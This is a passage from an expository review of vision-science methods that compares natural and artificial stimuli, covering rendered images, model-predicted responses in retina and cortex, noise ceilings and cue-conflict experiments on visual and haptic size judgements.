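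### The cost of leaving the correlations alone

Rust and Movshon saw that too much changes at once in films to identify a cause, and Vigliocco and colleagues acknowledge that research outside the laboratory has the same problem. *Keep it real* argues for putting naturalistic methods first, but accepts that they may resemble observational research and have less statistical power for rare events. *Retinal Encoding of Natural Scenes* (2022) calls the full complexity of natural scenes daunting even for research on the retina, one of the most thoroughly studied parts of the nervous system.

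Brunswik proposed leaving the correlations intact and separating the variables during analysis. This works when the correlations are moderate, but texture and disparity on real surfaces nearly always agree. If the correlation between them were 0.99, only about 2 percent of the variation in one would be independent of the other, because 1 − 0.99² is about 0.02. An ordinary regression would then need about 50 times as many trials to estimate their separate influences as precisely as it could with uncorrelated cues. An experimenter who introduces conflicts avoids most of these extra trials, but has to break the correlation that Brunswik wanted to preserve.

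## The case for controlled naturalistic stimuli

Rust and Movshon wanted stimuli they could specify completely, while Felsen and Dan wanted stimuli that drive the visual system as natural scenes do. Victor thinks both sides want both properties. In his view, anyone who hopes to understand a sensory system in general has to describe its behaviour over a wide range of inputs, using stimuli that drive its normal mechanisms. But an experimenter who only wants to know how the system responds to a particular set of natural scenes should, he says, show those scenes.

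If Victor is right, the disagreement is mostly about how to search the enormous range of possible images. For a perfectly additive system, any complete set of simple patterns would do, so spots of light would serve as well as gratings. But a tiny spot may have to be very bright to produce a measurable response, and addition is most likely to fail with sudden bright flashes. A grating varies smoothly, so addition is more likely to hold. Gratings can also be used to test for addition. If a grating flickers four times a second, an additive neuron responds only at that rate, so any response at eight times a second shows that addition has failed.

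These advantages fade beyond the first stages of vision, where many neurons respond to very few images and a neuron's response to an image isn't the sum of its responses to the parts. White noise is little help there because, although it could in principle produce any image, the chance that it will produce one that drives such a neuron is practically zero. Natural images offer a faster way to find the few images that do.

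### What makes an image natural?

Victor expects most readers to accept the argument so far. He then suggests, more speculatively by his own account, that natural images may have mathematical properties that nobody has yet worked out and that are as useful as those of gratings.

He imagines vision scientists who know no mathematical functions except polynomials, such as 3x² + 2x, and so lack the sines and cosines from which experimenters make gratings. They have to describe a film of a weight bouncing on a spring. The weight follows a simple law of motion in which its acceleration is proportional to its distance from the resting point. They could calculate its path numerically, but the curve would seem awkward because they would have no compact formula for it. Yet they could prove from the law alone that the motion repeats and that curves of different frequencies are independent of one another.

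A similar argument explains why the power of natural images falls with the square of spatial frequency, the fineness of the stripes in each component grating. As you walk forward into a scene, some objects pass behind you and the rest look larger, so fine detail becomes coarser. But the new view is also a natural scene, so its statistics should be the same on average. This requires each doubling of frequency to cover the same total power. Because an image has two dimensions, each doubling covers four times as large an area of possible gratings as the one before. So the power at any single frequency must drop to a quarter when the frequency doubles, which is the 1/f² spectrum that researchers observe.

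But random images with this spectrum look nothing like natural scenes, so other properties must matter too. Victor cites work that captured a wide range of natural-looking textures with as few as 16 variables. This suggests that a compact description of natural scenes exists, but does not provide one. Even a complete description might not be as useful for studying neurons as gratings are for studying additive systems. Gratings are useful partly because an additive system responds to each one at the same frequency, and Victor's argument provides no equivalent for neurons whose responses do not add.

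Nakai (2026), in *Beyond the dichotomy between controlled and naturalistic paradigms*, makes a related case about brain imaging. Researchers make assumptions when they choose the conditions of a controlled experiment, and they still make them when they show a film, because they have to choose which features of the film to relate to brain activity. Different groups have used the same brain recordings of people watching a film to study emotion, fluid intelligence and changes of belief. Nakai recommends designs that combine structure with variety. In one, people performed 103 tasks in a scanner, and the resulting models could predict brain activity during new tasks, a test that isn't possible in an experiment that compares two conditions.

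### Changing objects and lights instead of pixels

At Scarfe's symposium, Brainard explained why he uses computer graphics to study colour. To edit a photograph of a room so that it appears to be lit by a yellower lamp, an experimenter would have to work out how the pixels should change for every surface, shadow and reflection. In a rendered scene, the experimenter specifies the objects and lights, and the program calculates the pixels by tracing paths of light. The experimenter can also start with a simple scene and add the complications of natural viewing one at a time to find out which ones affect perception.

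Brainard and his colleagues checked this method against a real scene. Radonjić, Pearce and colleagues (2016), in *Illumination discrimination in real and simulated scenes*, had observers in Newcastle look through a porthole into a box lined with coloured rectangles and lit by adjustable lamps. Observers in Pennsylvania saw a rendering of a similar box on two screens, one for each eye. Both groups had to distinguish lights that differed slightly in colour, and their thresholds were essentially identical. When the researchers changed the surfaces in the rendering, observers' relative sensitivity to bluer, yellower, redder and greener light also changed, so a result from the real box alone would have been accurate but would not have generalised to other surfaces.

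Physical accuracy can also get in the way of control. *Perceiving surface reflectance requires attention* tried to vary the surface of a rendered dragon independently of the colour that reached the viewer. The researchers had planned to do this by changing the lamps, but interactions between light and surface made that impractical, so they kept the lamps constant and put a simulated coloured filter in front of the camera.

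Roland Fleming, who studies how people perceive materials, called himself a "reluctant photorealist" at the same symposium. He considers gratings and Gabors the best tools for some questions, but no Gabor looks soft like silk or runny like honey. To find out why honey looks runny, an experimenter has to show people something that looks runny. A simulation also gives the experimenter the true shape, motion and paths of light, which a photograph does not. Fleming hopes that analysing simulations will eventually lead to much simpler displays that produce the same impressions.

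*Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks* (Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2026), a later study from his group, used 3,888 rendered images of 36 objects under 36 kinds of lighting, from three random viewpoints each. Observers adjusted a reference object until it looked as glossy as the one in the image. Their average settings correlated only 0.52 with the true reflectance, yet a typical observer's settings correlated 0.86 with the average of the others, so people tended to make the same mistakes. For some small sets of shapes or kinds of lighting, the settings matched the true reflectance much better, so a smaller experiment could have made people seem good at judging gloss. Brunswik had warned against generalising from a few displays in this way, and synthetic images allowed the researchers to sample more widely.

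But rendering can also separate properties that usually occur together in the world, as Brunswik's opponents did. Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, made 10,000 images of bumpy surfaces in which gloss, relief and lighting varied independently. This gave them tight control over what a model could learn from the images, but we can't infer from it how often those combinations occur in real scenes.

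### Synthetic textures and graded photographs

To make a synthetic texture, an experimenter chooses some statistics of a photograph, then typically adjusts random noise until its statistics match. The experimenter controls which statistics are kept, and ideally everything else is random. For certain local rules, Victor's laboratory uses a procedure that guarantees the textures are as random as the rules allow. If people can tell such a texture from noise, the difference must come from the rule. Researchers have also linked people's sensitivity to different rules with the statistics of natural images.

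Textures leave out recognisable objects. Pettini, Bogler and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and perceptual scaling of high-resolution naturalistic images using Stable Diffusion*, wanted to vary photographs of objects in small steps, as one can vary the orientation of a grating. They used a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture matching a written description. For each of 108 descriptions, such as a fish in a coral reef, they kept the words fixed and moved gradually from one noise pattern to another. They made 200 pictures per description and chose ten of them.

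Pettini and colleagues first put the ten pictures in order using a computer measure of similarity. Then 1,113 people judged which of two pictures looked more like a third. The two orders agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and the researchers used the human judgements for the final order. In a memory test with 240 other people, accuracy fell as the wrong answer became more similar to the right one. The steps are therefore meaningful to observers, but the method does not control what changes from one step to the next. The fish's pose, its colour and the coral might all change together.

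### Images designed around a model

Experimenters can also use a model of a neuron to design an image. They adjust the pixels to increase the model's predicted response, then show the result to the real neuron. Victor reports that generated images have produced stronger responses in neurons deep in the visual system than natural photographs do. They have also revealed large discrepancies between the responses of neurons in V4, a later visual area, and the models' predictions. Photographs might not have revealed these discrepancies, because they drive the neurons less strongly.

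In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) took nine models that recognise handwritten digits and designed images to make two of them disagree. Whatever people see in such an image, at least one of the two models must be wrong. To make model A detect a 7 and model B a 3, for example, they scored an image by the lowest of four numbers: A's confidence that a 7 is present and that a 3 is absent, and B's confidence that a 3 is present and that a 7 is absent. A program started from noise and changed the pixels to raise this score, and the researchers accepted images that reached 0.75.

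Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. When two models that had learned only to label images disagreed about an image, it was usually meaningless to people, which counted against both models. The model that best predicted the ratings had instead learned what images of each digit look like. In a second experiment, with small photographs of objects and 60 observers, the best model combined the two kinds of learning. But no model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

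The rankings changed when Golan and colleagues looked only at ordinary images. Models that had learned only labels did better on ordinary digits than the overall winner, and the best model for ordinary photographs had come fourth overall. About seven in eight of the images in each experiment were controversial, so the overall rankings mostly reflect images that nobody sees outside a laboratory. Golan and colleagues reply that ordinary images are too weak a test, because a model with the wrong mechanism can learn to label them correctly. This is a good reply, but it supports the conclusion that all the models are wrong more than it supports any ranking of them.

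### When the generator is wrong

Whether errors in the generator matter depends on how the image is used. Golan and colleagues' experiment is designed to expose such errors. If a model represents a 3 incorrectly, the procedure will probably produce an image that reveals the mistake, and human observers provide an independent check. When an image stands in for a real scene, the same kind of error can mislead the experimenter.

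Pettini and colleagues had to replace 12.4 percent of their chosen pictures because of visible faults. Giraffes were the worst, often with the wrong number of legs. The remaining pictures looked convincing, but Pettini and colleagues describe them as "idealized" and less varied in lighting and surroundings than real scenes. An unnatural distribution of shadows across a thousand pictures would be much harder to spot than a wrong number of legs.

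Errors in rendering are easier to trace because the programmer has to state the rules. *Visually Significant Dimensions and Parameters for Gloss* warns that the choice of rendering model and the compression of a scene's brightness range can change how glossy an object looks. Morimoto and colleagues avoided lighting with an extreme brightness range so that their images would suit ordinary screens. The type of screen may matter too. *The Reality of a Head-Mounted Display (HMD) Environment Tested via Lightness Perception* gives average scores for lightness constancy, which is the stability of a surface's apparent shade under different lighting. The scores are 65 percent on flat screens, 80 percent with real objects, and 75 to 85 percent in the virtual-reality headset it tested.

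Morimoto and colleagues also showed that a model of gloss perception can learn the peculiarities of rendered images. They fitted two models to people's gloss judgements of renderings, one with a single filter and a larger one with three layers. The larger model predicted these judgements better. They then tested both on 185 photographs of real materials that eight observers had unanimously called glossy or matte. The single-filter model classified 91.9 percent correctly and the larger model only 71.9 percent. Some of what the larger model had learned evidently applied to the renderings and not to gloss in general, which only a test with other images could reveal.

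### Which natural properties can be left out?

Some details can clearly be left out. A painter does not calculate the path of every ray of light, yet *Perception of material appearance* found that people perceived materials very similarly in paintings and in renderings. But it is hard to know in advance which omissions are harmless. Radonjić and colleagues needed to build the real box to tell that their rendering was good enough, and building the real scene every time would defeat the purpose of rendering.

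Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, tested directly whether people notice when image detail is left out. They made synthetic versions of 20 photographs that kept the average strength of stripes of each width and orientation within small windows, but not the stripes' exact positions. The windows were wider further from the centre of gaze, where vision is less precise. Eight observers fixated the centre, saw two brief displays and reported which half had changed. The researchers estimated how wide the windows could be before people noticed a difference.

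The limit depended heavily on which images observers compared. When they compared a synthetic image with the original photograph, the limit was 0.065 times the distance from the centre of gaze, or about 0.65 degrees at a distance of 10 degrees. When they compared two synthetic images made from different noise, it was 0.252 times that distance, or about 2.5 degrees. Both synthetic images tended to look cloudy, so they were hard to tell apart even when neither looked like the photograph. An experimenter who never showed the original would have concluded that vision tolerates losing position information over windows almost four times as wide.

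How well people noticed the change also depended on the photograph. With the widest windows, they easily noticed it in a picture of New York, which was full of sharp edges, but did only slightly better than chance with a picture of a llama, whose coat already looked cloudy.

An image that people cannot tell from the original may still be unsuitable for recording from neurons. Each stage of vision discards some information, so two images can look identical to a person but produce different responses in the retina. An omission that is harmless in an experiment on what people see could therefore distort a measurement of a retinal neuron's receptive field.

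## Do models built on one kind of stimulus predict responses to the other?

Researchers can settle part of this dispute by fitting a model to a neuron's responses to one kind of stimulus, using it to predict responses to the other kind, and comparing the predictions with recordings. If the predictions are poor, the cause could be either the stimulus or the model.

### How to score a prediction

A neuron's response to the same film varies a little from one showing to the next, so even a perfect model cannot match a recording exactly. Researchers therefore show the film several times, average the responses and estimate how much noise remains in the average. The best score a model could get given that noise is called the noise ceiling.

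Suppose an experimenter records a neuron while showing a film ten times. Within a single showing, the neuron's firing rate has an average variance of 13, while the response averaged over all ten showings has a variance of 4. Averaging cuts the noise variance to a tenth but leaves the response to the film itself unchanged. The film must therefore contribute a variance of 3 and the noise a variance of 10, because 3 + 10 = 13 and 3 + 1 = 4. A perfect model could explain 3/4, or 75 percent, of the variance in the averaged response. If a real model explains 36 percent, it explains 0.36/0.75, or 48 percent, of the explainable variance. With N showings, a single-showing variance S and an averaged variance A, the largest share a model can explain is (NA − S)/((N − 1)A). Some researchers report correlations instead, which a reader has to square to get a share of variance.

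Without this correction, comparisons between stimuli can mislead. *Context Matters* reports that in recordings from macaque V1, the stimulus accounted for an average of 4 percent of the variation in spiking during natural films, 8 percent during moving bars and 11 percent during gratings. The analysis did not assume any particular form of receptive field, so the low figure for films need not mean that the model had the wrong one. Films may influence a neuron's firing less than gratings do, and activity elsewhere in the network may influence it more.

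### Is the stimulus or the model at fault?

When a model fitted to noise predicts a neuron's responses to films badly, researchers can fit the same model to films and test it on other films. If it still predicts badly, the model's equations probably cannot describe the neuron.

If a model fails on the second kind of stimulus but succeeds once it is refitted to those responses, the choice of stimulus mattered, but the equations may still be wrong. Suppose a neuron squares its input and an experimenter fits a straight line to its responses. Inputs of 0 and 2 produce responses of 0 and 4, so the line has a slope of 2. Inputs of 4 and 6 produce responses of 16 and 36, which give a slope of 10. The first line predicts a response of 12 to an input of 6, a third of the true value. The neuron followed the same rule throughout, although the different slopes make it look as if its behaviour changed.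 A model that could square its input would have predicted either set of responses from the other.

### The retina

Heitman and colleagues (2016) made this check in macaques in *Testing pseudo-linear models of responses to natural scenes in primate retina*. They recorded from ON parasol cells, which respond to increases in light, and OFF parasol cells, which respond to decreases. Both are ganglion cells, whose fibres carry signals from the eye to the brain. Their model started with a linear filter, like the old standard model of V1. After they fitted it to white noise, it accurately predicted responses to more white noise but not to photographs that moved as if the eye were scanning them. It also failed on the moving photographs when they fitted it to that kind of stimulus, so fitting it to white noise was not the main problem.

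Such a model leaves out how a ganglion cell pools its inputs. The cell receives signals from many bipolar cells, which may pass on changes in one direction much more strongly than changes in the other. Suppose one bipolar cell signals +1 because its patch got brighter and another signals −1 because its patch got darker. A linear ganglion cell adds them to get 0. If the bipolar cells pass on only positive signals, the total is 1, so the ganglion cell responds even though the average brightness has not changed. Experimenters detect this by repeatedly swapping the light and dark stripes of a grating, which makes a nonlinear cell respond to every swap.

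In *Retinal Encoding of Natural Scenes*, Karamanlis, Schreyer and Gollisch explain why this effect might not matter outside the laboratory. The gratings have high contrast and no coarse pattern, so even a tiny nonlinearity produces a visible response. Because neighbouring points in natural images are correlated, strong fine detail may rarely fill the centre of a receptive field. Regular swapping could also put the retina into an unnatural state of adaptation.

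Maxwell Turner and Fred Rieke tested in macaques whether cells' responses to artificial gratings predict their responses to natural images. They compared each cell's response to a patch of a natural image with its response to a uniform spot of the same average brightness. A cell that pools its inputs linearly should respond equally to both. OFF parasol cells did not, so their nonlinearity mattered for natural images too. ON parasol cells did respond about equally, although they pool their inputs nonlinearly when they respond to gratings whose light and dark bars swap places. A model of ON parasol cells based on those gratings would therefore mispredict their responses to natural images.

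This is one of the clearest cases in which results from an artificial stimulus do not hold for natural vision. Later work linked the difference partly to rapid adaptation in the photoreceptors, which changes the balance of excitation and inhibition reaching the ganglion cell. The difference does not require a separate mechanism for natural scenes, and a model that included this adaptation might predict both results.

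For many other cells, the nonlinearity that experimenters found with gratings does improve predictions of responses to natural scenes. In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, Karamanlis and colleagues (2025) also used this nonlinear pooling to explain why ganglion cells in marmosets and mice fired together when natural shifts of gaze landed on areas of high local contrast.

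### The visual cortex

David, Vinje and Gallant (2004) ran the cross-stimulus test on V1 in *Natural stimulus statistics alter the receptive field structure of V1 neurons*. They showed awake macaques rapid sequences of gratings and films that imitated natural vision. They fitted the same type of model to each set of responses, then used each model to predict responses to new natural films. On average, the models fitted to natural films were more than twice as accurate as those fitted to gratings, and they did better in over 75 percent of neurons.

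The two fits differed mainly in inhibition. With natural films, inhibition late in the response was often stronger, and the patterns that inhibited a neuron changed more than the patterns that excited it. These differences in inhibition fully accounted for the gap in accuracy. So the fits to gratings described what excites a V1 neuron reasonably well, but described what suppresses it poorly. As with the neuron that squares its input, the model may have been too simple to describe the neuron's behaviour with both stimuli.

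David and Gallant (2005), in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, compared models using the same natural films. They recorded from 72 V1 neurons in two awake macaques during the films, fitted each model to about 90 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. A linear model, which weighted the brightness of each point, explained 21 percent of the explainable variance. Another model first calculated how strongly each frame contained stripes of each width and orientation, ignoring where the stripes fell, as complex cells do. It explained 40 percent.

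A better model therefore helped about as much as a better stimulus had in the 2004 experiment, but it still left 60 percent unexplained. Deep networks have since improved predictions further. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, for example, reports such gains for 262 neurons. Some of the apparent special effect of natural images was therefore due to weaknesses in the models.

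But a better model does not help if the stimulus never activates part of the neuron's receptive field. Almasi, Meffin and colleagues (2020), in *How stimulus statistics affect the receptive fields of cells*, studied cat V1 with a model that allows several filters per neuron. They fitted it to responses to white noise and to natural scenes with the same overall contrast. The natural scenes revealed about twice as many filters. Higher firing rates did not explain the difference, which probably arose because certain features reach much higher contrast in natural scenes than in noise.

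This is a failure of white noise, though not of artificial stimuli in general. A neuron's additional filter is hard to find, but once an experimenter knows about it, a synthetic pattern can activate it strongly.

### From natural films to artificial patterns

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in the other direction, reported in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. They recorded from about 66,000 neurons in the visual cortex of eight mice during more than 900 minutes of natural film, and trained one neural network to predict the responses. The network's shared core turns a film into visual features. To predict a neuron's response, the network weights those features at the position of the neuron's receptive field. Other parts correct for where the mouse is looking, how fast it is running and how wide its pupils are.

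Wang and colleagues then froze the core and applied it to four new mice, with roughly 8,000 to 10,000 neurons each. They fitted the rest of the network using 4 to 76 minutes of natural film from each mouse. They tested the network's predictions for new films, photographs and four types of artificial stimulus that they had not used in training: drifting Gabors, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of moving dots.

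A model fitted to a new mouse's responses to 16 minutes of film predicted that mouse's responses to Gabors with a median correlation above 0.55, where 1 is the noise ceiling. That is about 30 percent of the explainable variance. With less than 30 minutes of film, the median correlation for new natural films passed 0.65, or about 42 percent of the explainable variance.

The network could also be used to estimate many neurons' preferred orientations without showing the mice any gratings. Wang and colleagues showed moving noise patterns to three mice, then gave the same patterns to the network and compared the preferred orientations. For the 11 percent of neurons that were most selective for orientation according to the network, the median difference was 4 degrees. With a looser criterion that included 43 percent of neurons, it was 7 degrees. The comparison is less informative about the other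 57 percent, many of which may not strongly prefer any orientation.

Earlier models trained on natural films predicted responses to artificial stimuli poorly, and a shortage of data seems to be part of the reason. Networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of film to predict responses to Gabors as well as the pooled network did with 16 minutes. A different core design that Wang and colleagues tried performed very similarly on all six kinds of stimulus, provided it was trained on the full amount of film.

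Li (2025), in *Characterize neuronal responses to natural movies in the mouse superior colliculus*, found a looser correspondence in a midbrain area that receives signals directly from the retina. Li sorted 3,414 neurons from 16 mice into 16 groups by their responses to four natural films, then compared these groups with 24 cell types that he and Markus Meister had defined earlier with artificial stimuli. In 11 of the groups, five of the cell types supplied more than half of the neurons. Li concludes that the area represents visual information in much the same way whatever the stimulus. But Li did not test prediction, and some of the overlap could arise because neurons of the same type tend to lie close together, so their receptive fields are likely to cover similar parts of the film.

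### From photographs to synthetic images

Human brain scans give a less favourable result. The Natural Scenes Dataset contains eight people's brain responses to more than 70,000 photographs. For *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (2026), Gifford, Cichy and colleagues scanned the same people as they viewed 284 other images. These included noise, single words, spiral gratings and altered scenes, such as line drawings and upside-down photographs.

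Gifford and colleagues predicted the response at each point on the surface of the brain from a weighted sum of visual features, which they took from networks trained on photographs. They fitted the weights using only responses to the original photographs. The models predicted responses to new photographs much better than responses to the synthetic set. One model explained 40 percent of the explainable variance for altered scenes, about as much as for ordinary photographs, but only 13 percent for spiral gratings.

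Weak brain responses do not explain the models' lower scores on the synthetic images, which accounted for roughly 36 to 80 percent of the variance in the visual cortex's responses to a single showing, compared with 20 to 60 percent for the photographs. Differences between scanning sessions explained part of the gap. When Gifford and colleagues fitted and tested the models on separate sessions, scores fell by 6.5 percentage points for photographs but hardly changed for synthetic images. Viewing times and tasks also differed between the two sets, but the models still did worse on the synthetic images in the control tests.

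The choice of network mattered more for synthetic images than for photographs. Gifford and colleagues compared AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, with a newer vision transformer. Their scores differed by at most 10 percentage points on photographs but by as much as 25 on synthetic images. Another comparison used two networks with the same architecture, one trained to label photographs and the other trained without labels, partly on greyscale and blurred versions of photographs. The second predicted responses to the synthetic images better throughout the visual cortex, possibly because its training images were more like them.

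Rust and Movshon's recommendation therefore also works in reverse, with artificial stimuli used to test models built with natural ones. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues found this with striped patterns. Another group used the synthetic images to test whether each visual area builds on the one before it. Models with and without this hierarchy had predicted responses to photographs almost equally well, but those without it predicted responses to the synthetic images better.

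Prediction accuracy can also drop from one group of natural images to another. Gifford and colleagues set aside photographs that evoked unusual brain responses and trained a model without them. The model predicted responses to these photographs worse than responses to more typical ones, but better than responses to synthetic images. Across the types of synthetic image, accuracy tended to fall as brain responses became less like those to the training photographs, though the correlation was only −0.36. This difference in brain responses therefore explains some of the drop in accuracy, but other properties of the images must matter too.

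It is unclear why the mouse network performed better on Gabors than these models did on spiral gratings. One plausible reason is that Wang and colleagues trained their core to predict neurons' responses, whereas Gifford and colleagues used features that networks had learned from images alone. But the studies also differed in species, recording method and stimuli, so the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

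### From natural images to human judgements

Johannes Burge has applied the same kind of test to what people perceive. His models are ideal observers, which perform a task as well as the available information allows. In *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance*, Burge and Wilson Geisler (2015) built one for judging speed. They used natural films to find the most useful filters for this task, given the limits of the early visual system, and the best way to combine the filters' outputs. They then asked people to compare the speeds of similar film clips.

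People were less precise than the model, but their performance varied in almost the same way from one condition to another. Burge and Geisler could match the model to people's performance by adjusting a single number, the observer's efficiency. Suppose a model's sensitivity to three differences in speed is 1, 2 and 3, and a person's is 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. Multiplying the model's values by 0.6 gives the person's. This is a demanding test, because a model with one adjustable number can fit few patterns of results.

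Burge reports that observer models derived from natural images also predict performance with classic artificial stimuli. This suggests that, in these tasks, people judge simple displays with much the same computations that suit natural images. The finding supports using simple displays, but it also shows the value of starting with natural images, which reveal what the computations are useful for. The approach works best where people are close to ideal, because a model of the best strategy would not identify a poor one.

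### Which claims from 2005 have held up?

Rust and Movshon argued that models predicted responses poorly because the models left out known mechanisms. This explanation has held up well in both the macaque retina and V1. Their claim that nobody had found a V1 response that the new standard model couldn't explain is harder to assess because of the measurement problem they acknowledged.

Karamanlis, Schreyer and Gollisch describe a similar problem in modelling the retina. Researchers can measure each mechanism with a custom-made stimulus and combine the results into a model, or they can fit a complete model all at once. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet tested whether a model of the first kind could predict responses to natural scenes. The mechanisms may also affect one another. For example, light in the surround can make a ganglion cell pool its central inputs more linearly, so a measurement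 of the centre alone would not hold for a full scene.

Rust and Movshon's doubts about fitting models to natural stimuli now look too pessimistic, at least when there are many hours of recordings. But they were right that a model that fits well still has to be interpreted. Wang and colleagues, for example, had to show their network artificial patterns to find out which orientations its neurons preferred.

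Felsen and Dan's case for natural stimuli has also gained support. Using natural films changed the inhibition estimated in models of macaque V1, and natural scenes revealed filters in cat V1 that noise had not. Their stronger suggestion, that natural and artificial stimuli engage entirely different mechanisms, has less support. In mouse visual cortex, a network trained only on natural films also predicted responses to Gabors, dots and noise, which it should not have been able to do if the mechanisms were entirely different.

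## The case for measuring perception with cue conflicts

Even if a model predicts responses to both gratings and nature films, we may not know how much each cue contributes to what a person sees. Real objects make this hard to find out because their cues agree. Suppose someone looks at a bar 55 mm tall while holding it between finger and thumb, and both senses are right on average. The average judgement will be 55 mm whether vision has 80 percent of the influence (0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 55) or only 10 percent (0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 55).

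Now suppose the bar looks 55 mm tall but feels 59 mm tall. Someone who gives vision 80 percent of the influence should judge it to be 55.8 mm tall on average, and someone who gives vision 10 percent should say 58.6 mm. The conflict reveals an existing difference in how much they rely on each sense. Testing the senses separately would not reveal it, because how well people judge by touch alone does not show how much they rely on touch when they can also see.

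### The weighted-average model

Most researchers who use conflicts want to test a particular theory of the weights. If a person looks at the same bar many times, the estimates of its height scatter around an average. A cue's reliability, r, is the inverse of the variance of its estimates. In the weighted-average model, the weight of a cue is its reliability divided by the sum of the reliabilities. For vision (V) and touch (H, for "haptic"):

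- weight of vision: w<sub>V</sub> = r<sub>V</sub> / (r<sub>V</sub> + r<sub>H</sub>), and likewise for touch
- combined estimate: w<sub>V</sub> × seen height + w<sub>H</sub> × felt height
- reliability of the combined estimate: r<sub>V</sub> + r<sub>H</sub>

Suppose the estimates from vision have a standard deviation of 2 mm and those from touch 4 mm. The variances are 4 and 16, so the reliabilities are 0.25 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.3125. Vision has a weight of 0.25/0.3125 = 0.8, and touch has a weight of 0.2. The combined estimate has a variance of 1/0.3125 = 3.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.79 mm. A bar that looks 55 mm tall and feels 59 mm tall should therefore seem 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 59 = 55.8 mm tall.

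The less reliable sense still helps a little, because it reduces the standard deviation from 2 mm to 1.79 mm. The benefit is greatest when the cues are equally reliable. If touch also had a standard deviation of 2 mm, the combined value would be 1.41 mm. Having two cues to the same property also helps when one is missing or degraded, because the other can substitute for it (Ernst, 2006).

Landy, Banks and Knill explain in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration* that no other unbiased way of combining cues gives less variable estimates than this rule if each cue is right on average, its errors follow a bell curve, and errors in one cue are independent of errors in the other. People might combine cues in some worse way, so the model needs testing.

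### Modified weak fusion

Averaging cues only makes sense if they are in the same units, and depth cues often aren't. The depth that corresponds to a given disparity grows roughly with the square of the viewing distance, so disparity alone does not give a depth in centimetres. Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995), in *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination*, called supplying the missing information "promotion", for example by using the observer's movement to work out the distance.

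Landy and colleagues' model, modified weak fusion, is a compromise between weak and strong fusion. In weak fusion, the visual system estimates depth separately from each cue and averages the results, which cannot work if the estimates are in different units. In strong fusion, the cues can interact in any way. Landy and colleagues thought this made strong fusion almost useless as a hypothesis, because it could fit any result. Modified weak fusion lets cues interact only for promotion, which puts their estimates into the same units. The visual system then averages the estimates, giving more weight to cues that are more reliable at that place in the scene. It also discounts a cue that disagrees too much with the others.

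An experiment by Johnston, Cumming and Landy gives some evidence of promotion. People judged whether simulated cylinders had a circular cross-section. From two metres away, disparity alone made the cylinders look too shallow, and so did motion alone when the display had only two frames. With both cues, people judged the shape correctly. The average of two underestimates is still an underestimate, so the cues probably interacted, though unintended cues that the screen was flat could have a similar effect.

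Changes in the weights are easier to notice. When you close one eye, disparity disappears, but the world does not suddenly look flat. If disparity kept its usual weight and signalled no depth, everything should look much shallower.

### How perturbation analysis works

Because the weights depend on the situation, an experimenter needs to measure them without changing the situation much. Landy and colleagues proposed making one cue differ slightly from the others and measuring how much the percept shifts with it. They called this perturbation analysis, after a similar technique in engineering. They compared it to research on colour vision, where experimenters make only small changes to a test colour because a large change would alter the eye's state of adaptation, and therefore the mechanism they want to measure.

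Ernst and Banks (2002) applied the method to vision and touch. Their observers looked into a mirror at a random-dot stereogram of a horizontal bar, which stood out 3 cm from its background. Two robotic devices below the mirror, where observers could not see their hand, pushed against the thumb and index finger as a solid bar would. Ernst and Banks could therefore set the bar's seen and felt heights independently. They could also make vision less reliable by shifting the dots randomly in depth.

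The experiment had three kinds of trial. On vision-only trials, observers saw two bars in turn, for a second each, and said which was taller. One was always 55 mm tall and the other varied. Touch-only trials worked the same way. These trials measured the noise in each sense. The threshold was the difference in height at which observers identified the taller bar 84 percent of the time. Because both bars produce noisy estimates, this threshold is √2 times the standard deviation of a single estimate.

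The threshold for touch was about 4.7 mm. For vision, it was about 2.2 mm with no added noise and 11 mm with the most noise. The √2 cancels out in the weights, so the thresholds can be used in place of the standard deviations. With no added noise, the predicted weight of vision is 4.7²/(2.2² + 4.7²), or about 0.82. With the most noise, it is 4.7²/(11² + 4.7²), or about 0.15.

On the remaining trials, observers saw and felt two bars, one after the other. One bar's seen and felt heights were equal. The other's differed by 0, 3 or 6 mm in either direction, and the two heights averaged 55 mm. Ernst and Banks varied the height of the consistent bar to find the point of subjective equality, where it seemed as tall as the inconsistent one. Suppose a bar that looks 52 mm tall and feels 58 mm tall matches a consistent bar of 53.1 mm. The match is 4.9 mm from the felt height, and the seen and felt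 heights are 6 mm apart, so vision has a weight of 4.9/6, or about 0.82.

The measured weights were close to the predicted ones. As Ernst and Banks added visual noise, the match moved from near the seen height to near the felt height. The noise level changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so observers must have adjusted the weights within the one second each bar was presented. Thresholds with both senses were also close to the predictions. There were only four observers, but the predicted weights and thresholds were computed from the single-sense trials alone.

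This experiment also offered an explanation for visual capture, an old puzzle. In the 1960s, people who grasped a square while looking at it through a distorting lens perceived the rectangle that they saw, and touch hardly mattered. In the weighted-average model, vision dominates whenever it is much more reliable than touch, so the model needs no special rule in favour of vision. The model also predicts that touch will dominate if vision becomes unreliable enough. Ernst and Banks found that it does, which contradicts a rule that vision always dominates.

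Helbig and Ernst (2007), in *Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch*, extended the work from size to shape. They used real objects, so the result does not depend on robotic devices or computer displays.

### Are the conflicts small enough?

In a later chapter, Landy and colleagues acknowledge the objection that artificial conflicts may be larger than everyday ones and so change how observers combine the cues. One reply is that some disagreement is normal. Even with a real bar, noise will make the seen and felt heights differ slightly almost every time. If the brain treated every disagreement as a sign that something was wrong, it would almost never combine the senses.

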